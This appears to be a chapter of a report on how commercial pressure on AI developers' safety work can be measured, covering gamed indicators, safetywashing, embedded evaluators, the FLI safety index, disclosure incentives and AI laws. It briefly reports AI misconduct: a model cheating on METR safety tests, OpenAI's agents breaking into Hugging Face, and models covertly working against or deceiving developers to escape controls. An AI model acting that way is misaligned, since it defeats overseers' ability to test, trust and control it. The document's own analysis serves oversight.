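Hospital targets in England had better results. In the early 2000s the government published hospitals' waiting times and threatened to dismiss managers who missed their targets. Scotland had no comparable regime, so Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) used it as a comparison in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*. They found that the English targets did reduce waiting, and they found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely watched care or sent patients home in worse health.

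In 2001 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, reported that nine English hospital trusts had also inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

Another target required emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours. The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in the spring of 2004, according to the same office. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye examined the pile-up of patients who left just before the limit and estimated how long they would otherwise have stayed. The target shortened the affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14%. It also led doctors to admit more patients to hospital wards, which ends the measured wait. Much of the improvement was real, even though the pile-up looks like gaming.

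The hospital targets probably worked because a shorter wait is itself something patients need. An injury rate depends on reports from people who may lose a bonus by making them. A developer's refusal rate has the same flaw, since it depends on requests from staff who may fear the consequences of asking. The safety share of compute has a different flaw, because it measures the compute used for safety work rather than the results of that work.

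### Safetywashing

A developer can truthfully report higher scores on safety tests without doing any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the term to mean presenting general gains in capability as progress on safety. They collected dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that one underlying factor accounted for about three quarters of the variation. They used this factor as a capability score and calculated how closely the results of each safety test correlated with it.

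Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation with capability was about 0.8, so a developer could expect almost any more capable model to score better. Other safety tests had little to do with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were markedly less safe.

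A safety score that only tracks capability is useless as an indicator of commercial pressure. If managers halved the safety team's resources, the next model would probably still score better than the last, and the system card would record an improvement. Such a test can still be useful for other purposes, since people are better off with a chatbot that repeats fewer falsehoods. The study didn't show that companies had chosen these tests to mislead anyone. It recommended that researchers report how strongly a safety test correlates with capability, so that readers can see what the score measures beyond capability.

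The study covered models available by 2024. Since then, greater capability has begun to make some tests unreliable, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. A model may now score well on a safety test because it recognises the test.

At least one developer has improved how it accounts for work that serves both safety and capability. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that when Anthropic calculated that 6% of its research compute went to safety, it counted as capability work anything that advanced the two equally. That rule makes it harder to pass off product improvements as safety research, provided someone outside Anthropic checks how it classifies each project.

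### One relabelling, two better figures

Suppose a regulator requires a developer to publish its safety team's share of research compute and the rate at which managers refuse the team's requests. In the first year, the team uses 60 of the 1,000 units of compute in the research pool. Managers decide 50 of its requests and refuse 15 of them. The team also finishes 24 of the 40 dangerous-capability tests that an outside body says the developer should finish before its launches.

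In the second year, the developer moves its reliability group, which stops the product from crashing and from making up answers, into the safety division. The group uses 40 units of the same pool. It makes 100 requests, and managers refuse only three, because the others benefit customers. Everyone does the same work as before. The last column shows what would have happened if the original safety team had really received another 40 units.

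| | First year | After the relabelling | After a real increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of compute | 60/1,000 = 6% | 100/1,000 = 10% | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Refusal rate | 15/50 = 30% | 18/150 = 12% | 5/50 = 10% |
| Listed tests finished before launch | 24/40 = 60% | 24/40 = 60% | 36/40 = 90% |

The two required figures improve almost as much after the relabelling as after the real increase. Both depend on who counts as safety staff, so a single change to the organisation chart moves them together, and an outsider can't use one to confirm the other.

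The change shows up in the share of listed tests that were finished. That share doesn't depend on which team runs the tests, and the developer can't shorten a list that someone else wrote before the year began. The developer could still rush through all 40 tests, so the outside body would need to repeat a few of them and compare the results.

### Making the figures harder to game

Fixed definitions would take little effort and would prevent the relabelling above. They would also prevent confusion like that over Anthropic's 12%, which Soni and Infobae both describe as safety's share of the research carried out by AI. But fixed definitions go out of date as the work changes. One written before developers had thousands of AI agents to monitor might leave that monitoring out.

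Raw records are harder to falsify than a summary, because several systems usually record the same event. A tester's refused request may appear in an email, a calendar and the log of a job that never ran. But there can be too many records to read in full. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

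Random sampling reduces the amount to read. If managers have altered 5% of the entries in a request log and an auditor checks 60 entries at random, the chance of finding at least one altered entry is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

But a sample from the log can't reveal requests that nobody filed. To find those, an auditor could pick safety staff at random and ask each one privately what they had wanted but not asked for. This works only if the company doesn't choose whom the auditor meets.

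An auditor can also choose the indicators after the period ends. Suppose the developer has manipulated three of ten possible figures and the auditor draws two at random. The chance that both are manipulated is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 7%. But the developer must keep honest records for all ten, which is expensive, and readers can't follow a trend unless a few of the same figures appear every year. If the developer makes the choice, it will again be selecting on noise, because it will pick whichever figures happened to look good.

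Pairing measures makes manipulation easier to detect, because improving one figure dishonestly should make the other worse. If a manager lowers the refusal rate by discouraging requests, for example, more staff should say in an anonymous survey that they have stopped asking. For AI research more broadly, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics from different kinds of records, including spending, researchers' time and incidents. A company under enough scrutiny might try to manipulate all of these together, but it would be difficult.

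### Who pays the auditor

All of these defences depend on an outsider who wants to find faults. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. They also warn about assessors who depend on one client for regular work, own shares in it or hope for a job there.

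Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than commercial pressure, but the experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report.

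### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that evaluators could follow decisions about models, speak directly to employees and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. This access would cover much of what outsiders need to know about commercial pressure.

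Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In the long term, Anthropic wants the money to come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter the same day asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

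METR has a better claim to independence. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it model access and free usage, which also support its own research (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

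Developers and evaluators found it harder to agree on what evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised that they could publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication in early October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

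Anthropic's terms had become much more generous by 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text.

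Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also keeps the right to approve what new evaluators publish until it has established a working relationship with them. A new evaluator that wants wider access therefore has a reason not to annoy the company.

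METR published two reports on 5 November. It used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff to estimate that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving around twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers previously lacked this kind of outside check on a company's pace, but the estimate doesn't measure how often Anthropic's managers refuse safety requests.

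### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, staff who saw the dismissals may be less frank with an auditor.

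The table gives the first tasks of the four assessors that OpenAI signed up in November, and some of the limits on them.

| Assessor | First task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who aren't on an approved list |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
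| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, and can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. thezvi also notes that Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a tester said that a manager had refused her more time, and no document recorded the refusal, OpenAI could keep her account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then only say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

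According to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging system employees use. Many informal refusals probably leave a trace there. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model, which is much closer to commercial pressure.

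By December 2026, METR had published findings from inside Anthropic, while the first embedded assessments at OpenAI had only recently begun. thezvi observes that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. A court may examine that question first, because California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleged an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development before safety, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lawyers in such a case can usually demand internal messages that a company would not show to an assessor working under a voluntary agreement.

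### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive reports from both.

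The auditors are to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An auditor could confirm that a monitor works without asking whether managers ignored its alerts to meet a launch date. The board committee is more promising, because it must ensure that the company fixes the problems the auditors find. A year earlier, most developers' safety frameworks contained no strong commitment to such a committee.

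Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and CNBC found that funding, access and reporting lines were still unresolved. The companies agreed to meet to develop standards. OpenAI has since said its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, so a company can count a narrow assessment towards its promise. The accord also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

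### Whether measurement crowds out judgement

Some people object to relying on indicators at all. The historian Jerry Muller argues in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018) that organisations that reward people for measured performance tend to replace experienced judgement with whatever is easy to count. The economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) made a formal version of the argument, showing that when an employee divides effort between two tasks and the employer can measure only one, rewarding that one more strongly can draw effort away from the other.

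A safety tester could face this problem if she notices something odd in a transcript and wants to spend a week on it while her team still has six tests to finish from the regulator's list. The figure that exposed the relabelling earlier would give her a reason to drop the more important work. The danger is greater because the science of evaluation is weak. Anka Reuel, who studies it at Stanford University, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as testing expands from single models to systems of several agents.

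The main reply is that when nobody keeps records, the judgement of whoever has the most authority usually prevails. Before the *Challenger* launch, the engineers were right, but the people who made the final decision never heard their judgement. A formal objection that had to reach those people would have given expert judgement more weight. The English hospital study also found no sign that targets had damaged less closely watched care, so displacement isn't inevitable.

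The objection is much stronger against rewarding people for a figure than against measuring it. A developer can publish its refusal rate without tying anyone's bonus to it, although it can't stop investors from reacting. The listed tests could also leave part of each tester's time free for problems nobody anticipated. When a figure changes, someone with access to the records and the staff should find out why, and should be free to conclude that a worse figure has a good explanation.

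## Developers that publish no comparable figures

Anthropic has published the safety share of its research compute and given METR's staff access to its records, so outsiders have figures they can dispute. Most developers publish nothing similar. Observers need to consider why a figure is missing before drawing conclusions from its absence.

### Why the figures are missing

| Reason for the gap | Developers affected | What outsiders lose | What they can still use |
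|---|---|---|---|
| The AI unit belongs to a larger company | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | The unit's own revenue, costs and compute | Framework wording, release and report dates, papers, departures |
| The company is private | OpenAI, Mistral, DeepSeek | Audited accounts and risk factors | Whatever safety documents the company chooses to publish |
| Another country's disclosure rules apply | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | Many of the reports that American rivals publish | Tests of released models, papers, incident records |
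| There is no separate safety team | Possibly xAI | Safety headcount, refusal rate, departure rate | Testing time, share of listed tests finished, incident records |

A large company's accounts combine the AI unit's costs with those of its other businesses. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had to list its risks before it sold shares, but the 38 pages of risks counted by Boston 25 News also covered rockets and satellites. Group profits are a poor guide to pressure on the AI unit, because a rich parent company can support a laboratory that earns nothing or demand a new model for its products by a fixed date.

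Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do publish safety documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, found that all three had safety frameworks by 3 June 2026. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, and that the model card summary did not mention them. The index prints the same answer, including the references to Gemini, under OpenAI's name, presumably by mistake.

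OpenAI is private, and the figures for its losses come from press reports, not published accounts. But it publishes a safety framework, system cards and a whistleblower policy, so outsiders can use most of the indicators that don't depend on financial data.

Chinese developers give much of their safety information to the state. They must file details of their algorithms, assess security before launch and report unlawful content to the authorities, and fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. The Future of Life Institute notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI, and cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. Z.ai is subject to the same national laws but answered the institute's survey, so those laws alone don't explain why Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. None of the three has published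 a safety framework, and neither has Mistral, a French developer that signed an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 to produce one.

If a company has no separate safety team, several indicators don't apply. Its refusal rate is zero refusals divided by zero requests, which is undefined, so recording it as 0% would wrongly give the company a perfect score. The index's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A small company might reasonably spread safety work across all its engineers, but those engineers may then report to the manager who set the launch date. The number of days spent on testing would still be informative.

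Companies that have safety teams rarely say how large those teams are. When the institute asked how many full-time technical staff worked on safety, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not say how many people were in them.

### Nine companies and 37 measures

For the July 2026 index, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. It used public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey sent out on 20 April. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

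| Company | Score (an A is 4.0) | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

All five companies that answered the survey rank above all four that didn't. If answering had nothing to do with rank, this would happen by chance once in 126 times. But the pattern has at least three possible explanations. Not answering may lower a company's grade, companies with weak safety practices may avoid surveys, or large American companies may have both better safety practices and more staff to fill in forms.

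The index also covers more than commercial pressure. A company could fail on its watermark and privacy indicators and still give outside testers as much time as they wanted. The indicators closest to commercial pressure cover whether a company's legal structure puts safety before profit and whether its employees can safely report concerns. The survey had no questions about safety spending or refused requests. It included a question about how long outside testers had continuous access before release. Only two companies answered it, and both chose "more than two weeks".

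### How silence lowers a grade

Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and one of the ten on information sharing. Suppose the experts gave those ten equal weight and a company raised its mark for this indicator from F (0) to A (4) by answering. Its information-sharing score would rise by 0.4, and its overall score by a sixth of that, about 0.07.

Another 0.07 points could have raised xAI's grade to a D-. The published grades appear to follow a rule that gives each company the highest grade whose value its score reaches. A D- is worth 0.7, and xAI's score would have been 0.72. The experts chose their own weights, so the real effect may have been larger or smaller.

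But a lack of disclosure explains little of the fall in xAI's score. The company scored 1.23 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, and its score fell by 0.58 in a year. The experts' criticisms in 2026 included reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children, and "gaping holes" in its testing for dangerous capabilities.

Experts also have less evidence to work with when companies don't disclose information. Meta keeps its full whistleblower policy private, and many of the details about it in the index come from Meta's survey answers. Without such answers, the experts disagreed about how to judge a company. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. As at Boeing, a lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.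 All three companies still got an F for governance.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The same problem affected its previous edition, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), which attributed the gap between leading and lower-ranked companies to both limited disclosure and weak evidence of systematic safety work. A reader who wants to know whether testers at the lower-ranked companies are under pressure cannot tell how much of the gap comes from each.

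Answering does not guarantee a better grade, however. Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, only 0.01 more than Alibaba, which did not. The experts rated Alibaba's models better than expected on safety benchmarks, and Z.ai admitted in its answers that it had no published framework.

Another of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The institute itself promotes that call, so two of the ten indicators measure how companies respond to the organisation that grades them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, several of the seven experts are also prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. Their grades could still be right, but a company that rejects the institute's politics could lose marks without treating its safety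 team any worse.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that release open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This is a reasonable objection to some of the tests of its models, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a safety framework, since Meta had one when it was also releasing open-weight models.

### Missing for a reason

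Suppose a researcher asks the same nine companies whether they log refused safety requests. Five answer, and four of those say yes. That is 80% of those that answered. As in a staff survey with missing replies, the share for all nine can only be placed between two limits:

lowest share = yes answers / all companies = 4/9 ≈ 44%

highest share = (yes answers + silent companies) / all companies = 8/9 ≈ 89%

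The gap between the lower and upper limits always equals the share of companies that did not answer, here 4/9 or 44 percentage points, so only more answers can narrow it. If a sixth company answered yes, the range would be 56% to 89%. If it answered no, the range would be 44% to 78%.

The 80% figure would be a fair estimate for all nine companies only if the companies that did not answer kept logs as often as the others. They probably don't, because a company without a log has more reason not to answer. If they were half as likely to keep one, the expected share for all nine would be about 62%.

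The same reasoning applies when an observer judges a single company by its silence. Suppose that 60% of companies with a poor record on refused requests stay silent, compared with 20% of companies with a good record. The likelihood ratio is 3, so an observer who had put the chance of a poor record at 50% would raise it to 75% if the company stayed silent. But if a government discourages companies from speaking, perhaps 90% stay silent whatever their record. The ratio is then 1, and the observer's estimate stays at 50%.

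DeepSeek is probably close to the second case. Its chief executive rarely speaks in public, and the company reportedly has an instruction from Beijing to consider. xAI's silence is more informative because it answered the previous survey, so habit cannot explain it. The survey arrived while SpaceX was preparing to list in June, and securities law makes companies careful about public statements before a share sale. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered while preparing to file for share offerings that spring, but their listings were further away, so legal caution could still explain xAI's silence.

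In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that sellers should end up disclosing what they know about their quality. If buyers assume the worst about a seller who discloses nothing, the best of the silent sellers gains by disclosing. Buyers then think even less of the rest, so the next best discloses too, until only the worst is left. The argument requires that everyone knows the sellers have the information, that buyers can check it, and that disclosing it brings no expense or legal risk. A count of refused safety requests meets none of these conditions. A company may never have made the count, outsiders cannot check it, and a lawyer could use it in court. An observer should therefore not treat every silent developer as the worst.

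### The penalty for answering

OpenAI told the institute that outside safety tests of its latest model finished after staff across the company had started using it. It also said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body when a model proved too dangerous to release. Based on these answers, the index recommended that OpenAI improve on both points. Its recommendations for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral mention neither, although nobody outside those companies knows whether they do any better.

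The criticism of OpenAI was fair, but its lawyers could reasonably decide to leave those questions blank next time. If reporters and regulators respond only to what companies disclose, they make secrecy the safer choice. Developers under commercial pressure have the most to gain from secrecy, so the published figures would increasingly come from companies with little to hide.

How an index treats blanks can make this better or worse. If it leaves them out of the average, a hypothetical Company B that answers only on the ten indicators where it does best, and averages 3.5, would score higher than a Company A that answers on all 37 and averages 2.5.

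| Treatment of blanks | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Count them as zero | 2.5 | 0.95 |
| Give the full possible range | 2.5 | 0.95 to 3.86 |

Ignoring blanks rewards Company B for hiding its weaknesses. Counting them as zero encourages it to answer, but treats missing evidence as proof of bad practice. The range is accurate but too wide to be a headline figure. An index could publish the range alongside the share of indicators for which it has evidence (27% for Company B). This would show how little Company B discloses without implying that it is unsafe.

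The institute wants its grades to create reputational pressure that offsets the rewards for putting profit first. Max Tegmark, its president, told Axios that companies had shown almost no interest in the survey at first and that more than half now took part. But five of eight companies answered for the December 2025 edition, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025), and five of nine answered in 2026, so the trend is not clearly upward. The five respondents also changed, because xAI dropped out, so any difference between the two years' average answers would partly reflect which companies took part.

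Reputational pressure can also lead companies to publish documents instead of improving conditions. The Future of Life Institute lists ways companies could raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", including publishing a whistleblower policy. Such a policy is useful if people trust it. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a critic.

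### Job advertisements, outside tests and incident records

Anyone can count a company's advertisements for safety jobs without its cooperation, but the count does not distinguish growth from replacement. A team of 20 that loses eight people and tries to replace them places as many advertisements as a team of 20 that plans to expand to 28. Companies may also leave old advertisements online, fill jobs privately or put "safety" in the title of a product job. The text of an advertisement can be more useful than the count. For example, it may show that the person who tests models for dangerous capabilities will report to the head of product, which the company's framework may not mention.

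Outsiders can test released models even when the developer publishes nothing. The index uses several public benchmarks, including two from Stanford University, and Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse on them than the other companies. Open-weight models are especially easy to study, because researchers can retrain them and look for abilities that a normal user would not find. But a good score may reflect a model's general capability more than its developer's safety work, and the experts thought that passing showed only "basic functionality".

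Outside tests would be better evidence of commercial pressure if they measured what the developer had missed. For example, an independent team could spend five days on each newly released model and count the serious flaws that a competent tester should have found. If a company's ordinary release had two such flaws and a release brought forward to match a rival had nine, rushed testing would be a likely explanation. A single bad release would still prove little, because the model might have been harder to test.

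Incident records show harm that has already happened, but the number of recorded incidents depends on how many people use a product and how closely reporters watch it. Suppose one chatbot has 500 million users and 20 reported incidents, and another has 50 million users and five. The second has a quarter as many incidents but a higher rate, at 0.1 per million users compared with 0.04. English-speaking researchers may also miss a failure that only the Chinese press covered.

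Some incident records are private. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had reported what. The institute found no sign that xAI or Mistral shared information in this way.

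Repeated outside tests are probably the most useful of these substitutes for judging a developer that publishes no comparable figures, because the tester controls the method. They still cannot show whether anyone at the company had asked for more time.

### What the law makes comparable

Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most ways of managing AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of them by law. Those laws could help with developers that publish no comparable figures, because a legal duty applies even to companies that don't answer surveys.

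California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Affiliated companies' revenue counts towards that threshold, so xAI's total includes SpaceX's. These developers must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the role of outside evaluators. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

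New York's RAISE Act takes effect next, on 1 January 2027, and covers a similar group of developers. In July 2026 the index listed Illinois's SB 315, which adds a requirement for independent audits, among state laws in force or due to take effect. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it.

The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The duties apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The strictest duties are for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply.

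A developer that trains its models cheaply may fall below both thresholds. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers used for each piece of text) and 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

An earlier DeepSeek model used a third of the training compute set as the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Later DeepSeek models may have used more. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but until it does, DeepSeek may have some of the lightest duties of any developer despite being one of the most secretive.

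Incident reports are the closest these laws come to a common measurement. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours once a developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU's code, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

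The American definition of an incident is narrow, however. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over a model, but only if someone is injured or killed. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the incident would probably count only under the deception clause. The warnings that staff saw in May and June would be even less likely to count, though they are better evidence of how the company responded to safety concerns.

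Most of these reports also go to officials. California will publish yearly summaries from 2027 without naming companies, so the public will be able to follow the total but not compare xAI with Google DeepMind.

None of these laws appears to require a developer to publish its safety spending, the safety requests it refused or the number of days it spent on testing. The EU's code comes closest, because it expects senior management to oversee how the company allocates staff, money and computing power to managing risk, and expects evaluators to have adequate time. An official could ask for evidence of both, but neither produces a public figure. The audits in Illinois could reveal that a company skipped a test its own framework had promised, but auditors would have no standard for testing time if the framework set no minimum.

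### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblowers can supply facts that no law requires a company to publish. California's SB 53 protects employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

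The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, would probably not have qualified. It also does not cover complaints about commercial pressure alone. A tester whose manager cut six weeks of testing to two would have to show that the cut created a catastrophic danger or broke the law, for instance by violating the company's published framework.

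New York employees can use the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. In the EU, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act took effect in August 2026. This protection extends to contractors and former employees, who can often speak more freely than current staff.

Some companies promise more than the law requires. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that their policies cover pressure to compromise safety standards or suppress safety concerns. But only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a dedicated policy, and OpenAI's did not protect former employees. At Meta, the chief AI officer, who runs the laboratory that builds the company's models, is among those who receive reports under its new safety procedure, so a complaint about a rushed launch could go to the executive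 responsible for it.

Legal protection for whistleblowers should matter most at the companies that disclose the least, because their employees may be the only source of information. xAI publishes no whistleblower policy, but SB 53 protects its California employees if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If xAI has no meaningful safety team, very few of them may qualify.
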